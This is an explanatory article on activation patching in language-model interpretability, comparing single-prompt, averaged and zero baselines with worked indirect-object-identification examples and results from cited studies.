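# Choosing baselines in activation patching: single prompts, averages over many prompts, and sample size

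## What activation patching does and where the baseline enters

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. It is used mainly on language models and belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces part of its internal state with a value recorded elsewhere, and measures how much the output changes. The replacement value is called the baseline. It can come from one other prompt or be an average over hundreds, and changing it may lead the researcher to a different account of the same network.

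### The parts of a transformer

The language models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. At every position the network keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at position *i* and layer *l* as

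$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *a* comes from the layer's attention heads and *m* from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions: a head takes a weighted mix of what this position and earlier ones hold and adds the result to the stream at its own position. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer the network turns the final position's stream into one score for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any of the intermediate values along the way.

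Since every component adds to the same stream, we can draw the network as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each node to every later one that takes in its output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that patching a node changes the input of everything downstream, while patching an edge changes the input of a single destination and so disturbs fewer other pathways.

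### Three runs on one sentence

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", a competent model continues with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied the task in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The prompts came from 15 templates, which are sentences with slots for names, places and objects. On 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the right name above the repeated one.

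The prompts follow three letter patterns. In the two that have a correct answer, A stands for that answer. The sentence above is BABA: John, Mary, John, and then the answer, Mary. Swapping the first two names gives ABBA, "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the answer is still Mary. An ABC prompt has three different names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", so nothing in the sentence singles out Mary over John. Wang and colleagues draw all three names at random, but the example here keeps John and Mary so that the same two logits can be compared.

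With the BABA sentence as the clean prompt and the ABC sentence as the corrupted one, the procedure that Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* goes like this:

1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen component, say one attention head, overwrite that head's output with the stored clean value. Everything after it computes as usual.

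The logits below are invented for illustration.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5 | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 14.2 | 13.7 | 0.5 |
| Patched | 14.8 | 13.1 | 1.7 |

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. To say how much the patch achieved, researchers place the patched run on a scale between the other two:

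$$\text{scaled effect} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.7 - 0.5}{3.5 - 0.5} = 0.4$$

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect on the behaviour, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the behaviour. This one head's clean output recovered 40% of the gap. Scores can also fall outside this range, and a head that works against the right answer can have a negative score. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same design to newer models, with the same three runs and the same ratio, but uses probabilities instead of logit differences.

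Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the logit difference to probability for two reasons. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logit difference are roughly additive. Probability doesn't behave this way, since raising one logit by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's also cancels any effect that raises both equally, such as that of components that make the model predict a name.

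They also describe a weakness of this measure. Suppose the corrupted prompt were "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for", where the right answer is John, and the Mary-minus-John difference there were −3.5. A patch that broke the output and left the two names with equal logits would give a difference of 0 and a scaled effect of (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5. Half the behaviour would seem to have been restored when none of it had, so they also advise looking at the two logits separately.

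### Denoising and noising

The patched run above is an example of denoising, in which the researcher puts clean values into a corrupted run and looks for what restores the behaviour. In noising, the researcher puts corrupted or averaged values into a clean run and looks for what breaks the behaviour. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

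In the same invented example, noising the head lowers the clean run's logit difference from 3.5 to 2.9. That is a loss of 0.6 out of 3.0, or 20%, whereas denoising the head restored 40%. Both numbers can be right. If another head does much the same job, noising the first one leaves the second at its clean value, and most of the behaviour survives. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the "Name Mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. Anyone who saw only that result would wrongly conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter.

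Components that depend on each other produce the opposite problem. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in a later layer turns the combination into "Prize". The corrupted prompt is random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because corrupting any one of them breaks the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", while the neuron's clean value already contains the result of everything upstream. Denoising can therefore restore the whole behaviour by patching one late component, yet reveal little about how the model produced it.

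### The baseline and the reference runs

In the worked example, the clean run supplied both the value written into the head and the 3.5 at the top of the scale. Meng and colleagues use "baseline corrupted run" for an unpatched run used for comparison, but elsewhere "baseline" means the replacement value, so "clean baseline" could mean either. From here on, "baseline" always means the value written in, and "reference runs" means the unpatched clean and corrupted runs. The donor prompt is the prompt that a baseline comes from, and the receiving prompt is the prompt whose run the researcher overwrites.

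The patched-in value and the reference runs can vary independently. Suppose the researcher replaces the stored clean value with the head's average output over 100 clean prompts, and the patched logit difference is 1.4 instead of 1.7 (again an invented figure). The logit differences in the reference runs are still 3.5 and 0.5, so the scaled effect drops from 0.4 to 0.3 entirely because of the change in baseline.

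Researchers can also hold the baseline fixed and change the corrupted run, which moves the bottom of the scale and, in denoising, changes the run that receives the patch. Zhang and Nanda did this with factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. They patched clean MLP activations into two kinds of corrupted run, one with random noise added to the encoding of the subject's name and one with a different landmark swapped in. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise, and this gap came from the corruption method, since the baseline was the same in both cases.

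Averaging adds another ambiguity, because a researcher with many prompts can average the activations before patching, the outputs after patching, or the effect scores. To average activations, the researcher records the head's output on each donor prompt and patches in the mean vector. Only this produces an averaged baseline. To average outputs, the researcher patches in each donor's activation separately and averages the resulting logit differences. With 100 donors and one receiving prompt, this takes 100 patched runs instead of one. To average effect scores, the researcher computes a score for each prompt and then takes the mean. The three results can differ even on identical prompts.

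The word "average" in a description of a patching experiment may refer to the scores rather than the baseline. Meng and colleagues report an average effect over 1,000 factual statements. They averaged the scores, but each value they patched in came from a single clean prompt.

### Circuits and faithfulness

When researchers patch components one at a time, they are usually trying to support a larger claim that a small part of the network carries out a given behaviour. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that the researcher claims carries out that behaviour. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads.

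Testing such a claim is itself a patching experiment, on a much bigger scale. The researcher leaves the circuit alone, replaces everything outside it with the baseline, and checks how much of the behaviour remains. That quantity is the circuit's faithfulness. As a percentage it is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{average logit difference of the full model}}$$

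In the IOI study, the full model's average score was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its mean over ABC prompts, and left the MLPs running as normal.

A high score is weaker evidence than it may look. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit without the heads that act as backups or work against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they were proposing. They still showed that it was incomplete, because removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model affected the two differently. The score also depends on the details of the test. When Miller and colleagues re-tested the 26-head circuit in 2024, some equally reasonable set-ups gave faithfulness above 100% and others below 0%.

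### Where the method came from, and what the replacement value decides

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, which Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001) developed in statistics. It separates the direct effect of a treatment from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In Pearl's example, a drug for a disease causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them also affects the disease.

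Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role the aspirin played above. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of this change passed through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes for "man", and measured the ratio again. Here the "man" sentence is the donor prompt and the "nurse" sentence is the receiving prompt.

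Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, arrived at the same operation in the same year but used it to check whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They replaced the vector at one location on input *i* with the vector from the same location on input *j*, which they called an interchange intervention, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They did this about 7 million times at a single location, once for every pair of examples in their dataset. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) calls the two inputs "base" and "source", and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the operation generally for causal models. Meng and colleagues call their denoising method causal tracing; its corrupted run is the clean prompt with random noise added to the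 subject.

In all these variants, the researcher picks the replacement value, and that choice determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A baseline from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence type, so it can only reveal components that deal with the landmark. A baseline from the Italian version of the prompt keeps the landmark and reveals where the model represents the language. Patching a component that behaves the same on the donor and receiving prompts has no effect, however much the model relies on that component.

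An average likewise removes what varies across the donor prompts and keeps what they share. Wang and colleagues therefore took their means over ABC prompts. In every IOI prompt one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI prompts would have kept that information and given the model part of the answer. But the ABC prompts still call for a name at the end, and the average preserves that, so the resulting circuit leaves out whatever makes the model produce a name. Miller and colleagues write that "the ablation partly determines the task," and argue that a researcher who wants the circuit to include that part of the computation should patch in zeros instead.

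## Baselines taken from a single prompt

A single-prompt baseline is an activation recorded from one donor prompt and written into the model's run on one receiving prompt. Researchers call this resample ablation when the aim is to remove information. Choosing the two prompts takes most of the effort, because a patch can only have an effect where their activations differ.

### Building a matched pair

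The researcher usually starts with a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour and changes one fact in it, such as the landmark in a factual prompt or one of the names in an IOI prompt. The two prompts need the same number of tokens because the patch copies an activation from one position in the donor prompt to the same position in the receiving prompt. If the new landmark's name is one token longer, every later position is off by one, and the patch overwrites the vector for "in" with the vector for "is".

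Prompts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, because tokenizers split rare words and long numbers into pieces. Zhang and Nanda built PairedFacts, a set of 145 pairs of factual prompts, by taking prompts from existing datasets and pairing those with equal token counts and different answers. For arithmetic problems, they limited operands to 250 in addition and subtraction and to 23 in multiplication, because large integers take several tokens. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used only single-token words that do not merge with the separator next to them, and confirmed that each prompt had the expected length before running it.

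The model should also get both prompts right, and the two right answers should differ. If the answers are the same, the clean and corrupted logit differences may be nearly equal, and scaling the effect then means dividing by a number close to zero. Wessel describes two filters. The strict filter keeps a pair only if the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least 90%, while the loose filter only requires each correct answer to be the model's top choice. Wessel used the loose filter because two of the three models rarely reached 90% on prompts with few examples, even when they answered correctly. Either filter narrows the claim the experiment can support. On one type of prompt with a single example, Gemma 2-2B was right only 17% of the time, so the pairs that pass the filter there may not be typical.

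The last step is to fix the pairing, so that every experiment on a given prompt uses the same donor. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables in language models, supplies fixed counterfactual prompts for every item in its training, validation and test data, because the counterfactual largely defines the task. If an IOI donor contains a randomly chosen name, for example, the model's task becomes preferring the right name to a random one, rather than simply producing the right name. Two circuit-finding methods scored with different donors would therefore be tested on different tasks, and we couldn't tell which was better.

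### One IOI pair, and what it cannot reveal

Suppose the receiving prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", with the answer Mary. The donor is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary bought flowers for", which differs only in the third name and has the answer John.

The two texts are identical up to the third name, and attention only reaches backwards, so the activations at all earlier positions are identical too. Patching any of them has exactly zero effect, even though the model has to read both names from those positions. The activations can differ from the third name onwards, so patching there can reveal heads that register which name is repeated or that carry this information to the end of the sentence. Components that make the model produce some name, regardless of which one, behave similarly in both runs, so patching them changes little.

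This pair also changes two things at once. The answer goes from Mary to John, but it also goes from the second name in the sentence to the first. A head that encodes "Mary" and a head that encodes "the second name" would both show an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda list other ways to alter an IOI prompt that separate such properties. Their examples, with the names in order of appearance, apply to the same receiving prompt:

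| Names in the donor | Answer | What the patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The answer's identity and its place in the sentence |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer's identity only, since it is the second name in both prompts |
| John, Alice, John | Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John, Mary, Alice | None | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | None | All the components that handle the names |

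The choice of corrupted prompt changed which heads Zhang and Nanda found. They patched clean head outputs into corrupted runs over 500 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the third name, as in the first row of the table, and measured the logit difference, they found one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones, they found all three Name Movers and none of the S-Inhibition heads.

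A likely reason is that S-Inhibition heads only redirect attention. In the second experiment, "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted sentence, so redirecting the Name Movers' attention can't restore the name, whereas a Name Mover's clean output already carries it. Running only the second experiment would have missed the S-Inhibition heads, and running only the first would have missed two of the three Name Movers. Zhang and Nanda advise corrupting different tokens wherever the task allows it.

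The same limitation applies to factual prompts such as the Colosseum and Louvre pair. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend narrow changes for exploring a model, because they make it easier to tell what each component responds to. To confirm a whole circuit, they recommend a wide range of donors that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles.

### The donor defines the variable under study

The dependence on the donor is part of the definition of an effect score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the noising effect of a component *e* on a clean prompt *x* as

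$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $M_e(x)$ is the value the component takes on prompt *x*, and $Y(x, m)$ is the output metric when the model runs on *x* with the component set to *m*. The effect score takes the corrupted prompt, which is the donor here, as an argument. A component's score is therefore defined only for a particular pair of prompts, and it varies a good deal from one pair to the next.

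For example, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied whether a model answering a multiple-choice question first picks the right option and only later looks up its letter. One of their prompts states that an object is white, asks for its colour, and offers (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. They altered such prompts in two ways. The first gives the correct option a different letter but leaves it in place, so the list might begin with (C) white and have (A) black third. The second keeps the letters in order and moves the contents, so that (A) is black and (C) is white. Both changes make the right answer C instead of A, so measuring the output alone would not distinguish them.

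Wong and colleagues then copied the residual stream at the line break after an option from the clean prompt into the altered prompt. Because the altered prompt paired the letters with different contents, they had to choose which option should receive the copied vector. They could match by letter, writing the vector for (A) white over the one for (A) black, or by content, writing it over the vector for whichever option now contained "white". The table gives the scaled effects, computed from the logit of the clean answer, for two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

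| Model | What the altered prompt moves | Matched by letter | Matched by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Letter | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Content | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letter | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Content | 0.91 | 0.71 |

With letter matching, the Llama patch restored 94% of the clean answer's logit when the letters had moved and 18% when the contents had moved. A researcher who used only the first kind of prompt would conclude that these vectors work wherever the letter matches, while one who used only the second would conclude that they mostly fail unless the content matches. Both results are correct for their own contrast. In Qwen the gap is smaller and reversed, so these results don't support a general rule about which contrast gives the larger effect.

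### Replacing a token or adding noise

Matched pairs take effort to build. Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, as Meng and colleagues did, needs no second prompt. These embeddings are the vectors that encode the tokens at the start of the network. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the key tokens with similar ones. They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. A noised prompt has no right answer of its own, so they used the matched prompt's answer as the alternative when computing the logit difference.

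In their factual experiment on GPT-2 XL, they restored the MLPs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. Similar results had led Meng and colleagues to place factual recall in the middle layers. The peak was hardly visible when they used token replacement instead.

Token replacement sometimes localizes effects more sharply than noise does. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, the effects were up to four times more concentrated with token replacement, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda also tested prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a later year. The two methods identified mostly different heads. The heads found with token replacement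 largely matched those reported in earlier studies of the task, while the results from noise were too scattered to locate much.

The best clue to the cause comes from IOI. On clean prompts, the Name Movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the third name kept this pattern and swapped the roles of the two names. Under noise, the heads split their attention between the right name (0.26) and the repeated one (0.21), which they don't do on ordinary IOI sentences. When Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads, the scaled logit difference recovered fully in the token-replacement run (1.04) but reached only 0.49 in the noised run.

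So the same clean baseline had about half as much effect in a run damaged by noise. Noise seems to disturb parts of the mechanism that the researcher isn't patching, so those parts no longer respond normally to the restored heads. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and the models they tested, GPT-2 models and GPT-J, date from 2021 or earlier. They recommend replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when no similar token of the right length exists.

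The amount of noise is also a problem. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer, which means the noise hasn't corrupted the run. In 2026, Méloux and colleagues examined this more systematically by extracting circuits from GPT-2 small at nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In their formula above, the noised prompt is the donor, so changing the noise changes the baseline. They used a fast gradient-based estimate instead of patching every connection, and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

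The overlap between circuits varied most near an amplitude of 0.2, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Some pairs of circuits therefore agreed much better than others at that amplitude, though the average overlap was not necessarily lowest there. A researcher who happened to choose 0.2 would be working at the least predictable setting in the range and could not tell this from a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend sweeping the amplitude and reporting how the circuit changes, since a small disturbance and a large one may pass through different components. Token replacement has no amplitude to set, although the researcher still has to choose the new word.

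### What else the donor carries over

A donor activation contains more than the variable the researcher wants to transfer. The vector at the end of a sentence may also hold the names, the topic and a partly computed answer, and patching overwrites all of it. With only one donor, there is no averaging to cancel out these details. If the patch changes the output, the cause may be the variable under study or one of these other details. If the patch fails, the donor activation may still have contained the variable, along with details that don't fit the new sentence and kept the model from using it.

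The low Llama score of 0.18 seems to be a case of such a failure. Wong and colleagues repeated that patch but transferred only one direction of the vector. They had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the residual stream whether an option is the correct one. With *w* as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the patched vector is

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupt}} + (w^\top r_{\text{clean}} - w^\top r_{\text{corrupt}})\,w$$

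Patching only the direction *w* sets the vector's value along *w* to its clean value and leaves the rest unchanged. The scaled effect rose from 0.18 to 0.75, so much of what the full patch transferred was evidently interfering. But the same one-direction patch scored −0.28 with the options matched by content, where the full patch had scored 0.70. Transferring less helps only if the remaining direction is the one that matters at that location, and finding it requires a trained probe.

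#### Donors with other words, and random heads

Wessel addressed the problem by changing the donor. The models saw lines containing two unrelated words followed by a repeat of either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (ABB), and had to complete a new line. With ten examples, Gemma 2-2B is almost always right. Wessel recorded the outputs of selected heads on ten-example donors and patched them into prompts with one example. That example was also the last one in the donor, so the two prompts shared words, and a patch could have succeeded by supplying the answer word itself.

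To test this, Wessel built donors that followed the same rule but had no words in common with the receiving prompt. The patch went into the "symbolic induction" heads, which an earlier study had identified as the ones that continue the pattern. A further control patched randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. These are the accuracies on ABA prompts with one example, in per cent, with 200 prompts for each figure:

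| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Same rule, other words | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, changing the donor's words made no difference, so these heads seem to carry the rule in a form that does not depend on the words. In Gemma, patching from the matched donor gave a gain of 54 points, and patching from the donor with other words gave 37.5, or 69% as much. In Qwen, the donor with other words gave 52% as much as the matched donor. The rest of the gain in these two models depended on the particular words, but with only the matched donor it would have looked like evidence for an abstract rule.

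The random-head results show that overwriting just any head with values from a ten-example prompt doesn't reliably help. Overwriting random heads lowered accuracy in Gemma. In Llama it raised accuracy by 7 points, which could be chance with 200 prompts, but is a reason to compare a patch with the random-head result as well as with the unpatched model.

#### Separating donor from receiving prompt by regression

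Even with good donors, a patched output usually reflects both prompts. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, estimates the two contributions separately. The experiment tells a model that it loves a certain number and then asks for its favourite animal, because earlier work had found that particular numbers raise the probability of particular animals. Velmurugan copied the residual stream at the final position from one number's prompt into another's and asked which number the animal scores followed. For each animal *a*, with donor *d* and receiving prompt *r*, the regression is

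$$z_a(\text{patched}) = \alpha + \beta\, z_a(d) + \gamma\, z_a(r) + \varepsilon$$

where $z_a$ is the logit of that animal minus the average logit of the others. The terms on the right come from the unpatched runs. If the output follows the donor entirely, β is 1 and γ is 0, and if the patch does nothing, the values are reversed.

Halfway through the layers of Llama-3.1-70B, β was 0.77 and γ was 0.19, so the patched vector largely determined the answer. At the same relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B, β was 0.04 and γ was 0.94, so the answer still depended almost entirely on the receiving prompt. These estimates required more than one pair of prompts. Velmurugan patched 128 pairs in both directions, so each baseline came from a single donor, but the conclusion was based on 256 patches at each depth.

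Velmurugan's first method subtracted the receiving prompt's score from both the donor's score and the patched score. It failed a check with mismatched donors because the shared receiving score was enough to make the two differences correlate. For example, suppose the patched score exactly follows the true donor's score, but a researcher regresses (patched − receiving) on (donor − receiving) using an unrelated donor's score. If all the donor and receiving scores are independent and equally variable, the slope should be 0 but is 0.5.

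In the corrected regression, mismatched donors gave coefficients near zero. Patching a prompt's own activation back into itself changed nothing. This second test takes little compute and catches coding errors, such as writing to the wrong position, that could otherwise be mistaken for a finding.

### The case for a single donor

Given these difficulties, a single donor may seem a poor choice, but it has two advantages. The first is that the patched value is one the model really produces. Mueller and colleagues cite this as a reason for counterfactual patching, in contrast to adding noise or fixing a component to a constant, which can put it in a state that no prompt would cause. (MIB also compares several kinds of ablation, a matter for a later section.)

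The second advantage is that the contrast is exact, as another of Wessel's experiments shows. The receiving prompt was an unfinished line with no examples, so nothing in it indicated either rule. Wessel patched it once from an ABA donor and once from an ABB donor, both ending in the same unfinished line. In Gemma, the ABA patch raised the share of completions following the ABA rule from 1% to 56%, and the ABB patch raised the share following the ABB rule from 7.5% to 72.5%. The receiving prompt was the same each time, so only the donor's activations could explain the change in answers. An average over donors of both kinds would have blended the two rules.

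Velmurugan points out a limit to the first advantage. The donor's vector comes from a real run, but combining it with the receiving prompt's other activations may create a state that no single prompt would produce. Matching the two prompts closely keeps this mismatch small, but it also means they share more of the computation, and the patch cannot reveal the shared part.

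## Baselines averaged over many prompts

Averaging an activation over many donor prompts cancels out most of the details that a single donor would carry over. Researchers call this mean ablation when they use it to remove information. *What is activation patching?*, from the documentation of the patching library graphpatch, usually uses "patching" for values taken from another run and "ablation" for constants such as zeros or a mean, though the library treats the two as the same operation.

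### From donor runs to a baseline

Building and using an averaged baseline takes four steps:

1. Choose the donor distribution, for example ABC prompts from one IOI template, and generate *m* prompts from it.
2. Run the unmodified model on every donor and record the output of each component at each position.
3. For each component and position, add up the *m* recorded vectors and divide by *m*.
4. Run the model on each receiving prompt and overwrite the chosen components with their means. In a faithfulness test, these are all the components outside the circuit.

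If $M_{e,i}(x)$ is the value of component *e* at position *i* on prompt *x*, the baseline from donors $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is

$$\bar{M}_{e,i} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} M_{e,i}(x_j)$$

and the effect score for noising becomes

$$S(e, x) = Y(x, \bar{M}_e) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

The formula no longer contains a particular corrupted prompt, but the score still depends on the donors through the mean.

Running each donor prompt once gives the means of all components, and these can be reused for every receiving prompt. With 100 donors and 100 receiving prompts, testing the first circuit takes 200 runs, and each further circuit takes another 100. This needs little memory because the code only keeps a running sum for each component and position. The number of donors needed, *m*, depends on how much the donors vary.

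### What a mean deletes and what it preserves

Suppose that one number in a head's output is the sum of a template part, a position part and a name part:

$$a = T + P + N$$

All the values in this example are invented. There are two templates, with *T* = 2 and *T* = 10, and two positions that hold a name, with *P* = 1 and *P* = 5. The name part is 5 for Mary and 3 for John, and it averages 4 over all the names in the donors. On a prompt from the first template with Mary in the first position, the head's output is 2 + 1 + 5 = 8. If the donors cover every combination equally often, these are the values a researcher could write in its place:

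| Baseline | Calculation | Value | Change from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor with John, same template and position | 2 + 1 + 3 | 6 | −2 |
| Mean per template and position | 2 + 1 + 4 | 7 | −1 |
| Mean per position, templates pooled | 6 + 1 + 4 | 11 | +3 |
| Mean per template, positions pooled | 2 + 3 + 4 | 9 | +1 |
| Mean over everything | 6 + 3 + 4 | 13 | +5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −8 |

The mean per template and position changes only the name part, from Mary's 5 to 4. The 4 is what the names have in common, so later components still receive the information that a name is present, but not which name it is. The single donor also changes only the name part, but it replaces Mary with John, which may push the model towards the wrong answer instead of just removing the information.

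Pooling the templates also moves the template part from 2 to 6. The net change of +3 is −1 from the name and +4 from the template, so most of the change is unrelated to the name. If the model's output changes, the researcher can't tell whether the name or the template caused it. Pooling the positions has the same drawback, with −1 from the name and +2 from the position.

Neither template produces the pooled template part of 6, so Mueller and colleagues' objection to constants also applies to means. A mean taken separately for each template and position can have the same problem. If half the names had a name part of 0 and the other half 8, the average would be 4, far from the value for any actual name.

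### How Wang and colleagues built the IOI baseline

Wang and colleagues averaged each head's output over ABC prompts at each token position, separately for each template (the second row of the table). Miller and colleagues put the number of prompts at around seven per template, so each mean averages only about seven of the roughly 105 prompts across all 15 templates.

Using a separate mean for each position fits the circuit's definition as a set of head-position pairs, which contains only 1.1% of all such pairs in the model. A Name Mover, for example, belongs to the circuit only at the last position. When Wang and colleagues tested the circuit, they left the head's output unchanged there and replaced it at every other position with its mean for that position.

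*Interpretability in the Wild* measured its circuit's faithfulness with an averaged baseline, but it used single-prompt baselines to find the heads. For the search, it paired each IOI prompt with one matching ABC prompt and patched activations from the ABC prompt into the IOI prompt along selected paths. It then averaged the effect on the logit difference over many pairs.

#### Why each template has its own mean

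Wang and colleagues separated the templates because the word at a given position can be a subject in one template and a conjunction in another. They wanted to remove the names from a head's output while keeping the grammatical information.

Two prompts might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John bought flowers for". If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the comma after "Then" shifts the rest of the second prompt one position later. Position 10 is the third name in the first prompt and the full stop in the second. If a head's output there averages 4 for names and is 0 for a full stop, the pooled mean over equal numbers of each prompt is 2. Patching in this mean halves the name signal in the first prompt and adds a half-strength name signal at the full stop in the second.

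The end of the sentence matters more because the Name Movers act there. Position 13 is "for" in the first sentence and "flowers" in the second, so a pooled mean at that position mixes a Name Mover's output when it is copying a name with its output when no name is needed. In the additive example, pooling templates only shifted the template part. Here it also mixes positions that play different roles in the sentence, which adjusting the template part can't correct.

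#### Prompts of different lengths

The same problem can arise within one template if some donors have names with more tokens than others. Wang and colleagues avoided this by filling the slots only with single-token names, places and objects.

When prompts differ in length, the researcher also has to decide how to handle the ends. Software usually pads the shorter prompts with filler tokens so that all prompts in a batch have the same length. If the filler goes on the right, the last positions of the longer prompts are averaged with outputs on filler tokens, unless the code excludes the filler. Filler on the left lines up the ends of the prompts. This would fix the misalignment in the two sentences above, where the extra token comes near the beginning. But if one sentence had "grocery store" in place of "store", left padding would misalign the first two names.

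One way around the problem is to label each token by its role and average separately over all third names, all final words and so on. Another is to use a single mean over all positions, which needs no alignment but is much cruder. Suppose a head's output is 13 at the last of 13 positions and 0 at the other twelve. Its mean over all positions is 1. Replacing the output with this mean at every position lowers it from 13 to 1 at the last position and raises it from 0 to 1 at the other twelve.

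### Zeros instead of a mean

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, noted a lack of consensus on best practices for ablation. One option is to write in zeros, which requires no donors. Wang and colleagues rejected this option because zero is an arbitrary value and because later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a built-in offset. They suggested that this might be why zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. In the additive example, the aim was to remove one unit of information about the name, but writing in zero changed the activation by eight units.

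The difference is clearer in the Tracr models that Miller and colleagues used. These are tiny transformers whose true mechanism is known because researchers compile them from a program instead of training them. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of previous characters that are "x". It has a connection from the input to an attention head, and the head uses only the encoding of each token's position from that connection.

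That encoding is the same on every prompt, so patching the connection from another prompt has no effect, and the connection appears unnecessary. Writing in zeros destroys the encoding, and the connection appears essential. A mean taken separately at each position would preserve the encoding exactly, as a single donor prompt does. A mean over all positions would give every token the same encoding, which destroys the information about position just as zeros do. In this case, how the researcher averages matters more than whether the baseline is a mean or a single prompt.

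Results on newer models are mixed about how often the choice between zeros and a mean matters. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a LessWrong post on Gemma-2-2B, that choice determined whether there appeared to be a circuit at all. The post covers only one layer and artificial A-B-A sequences, and it includes no single-prompt baselines.

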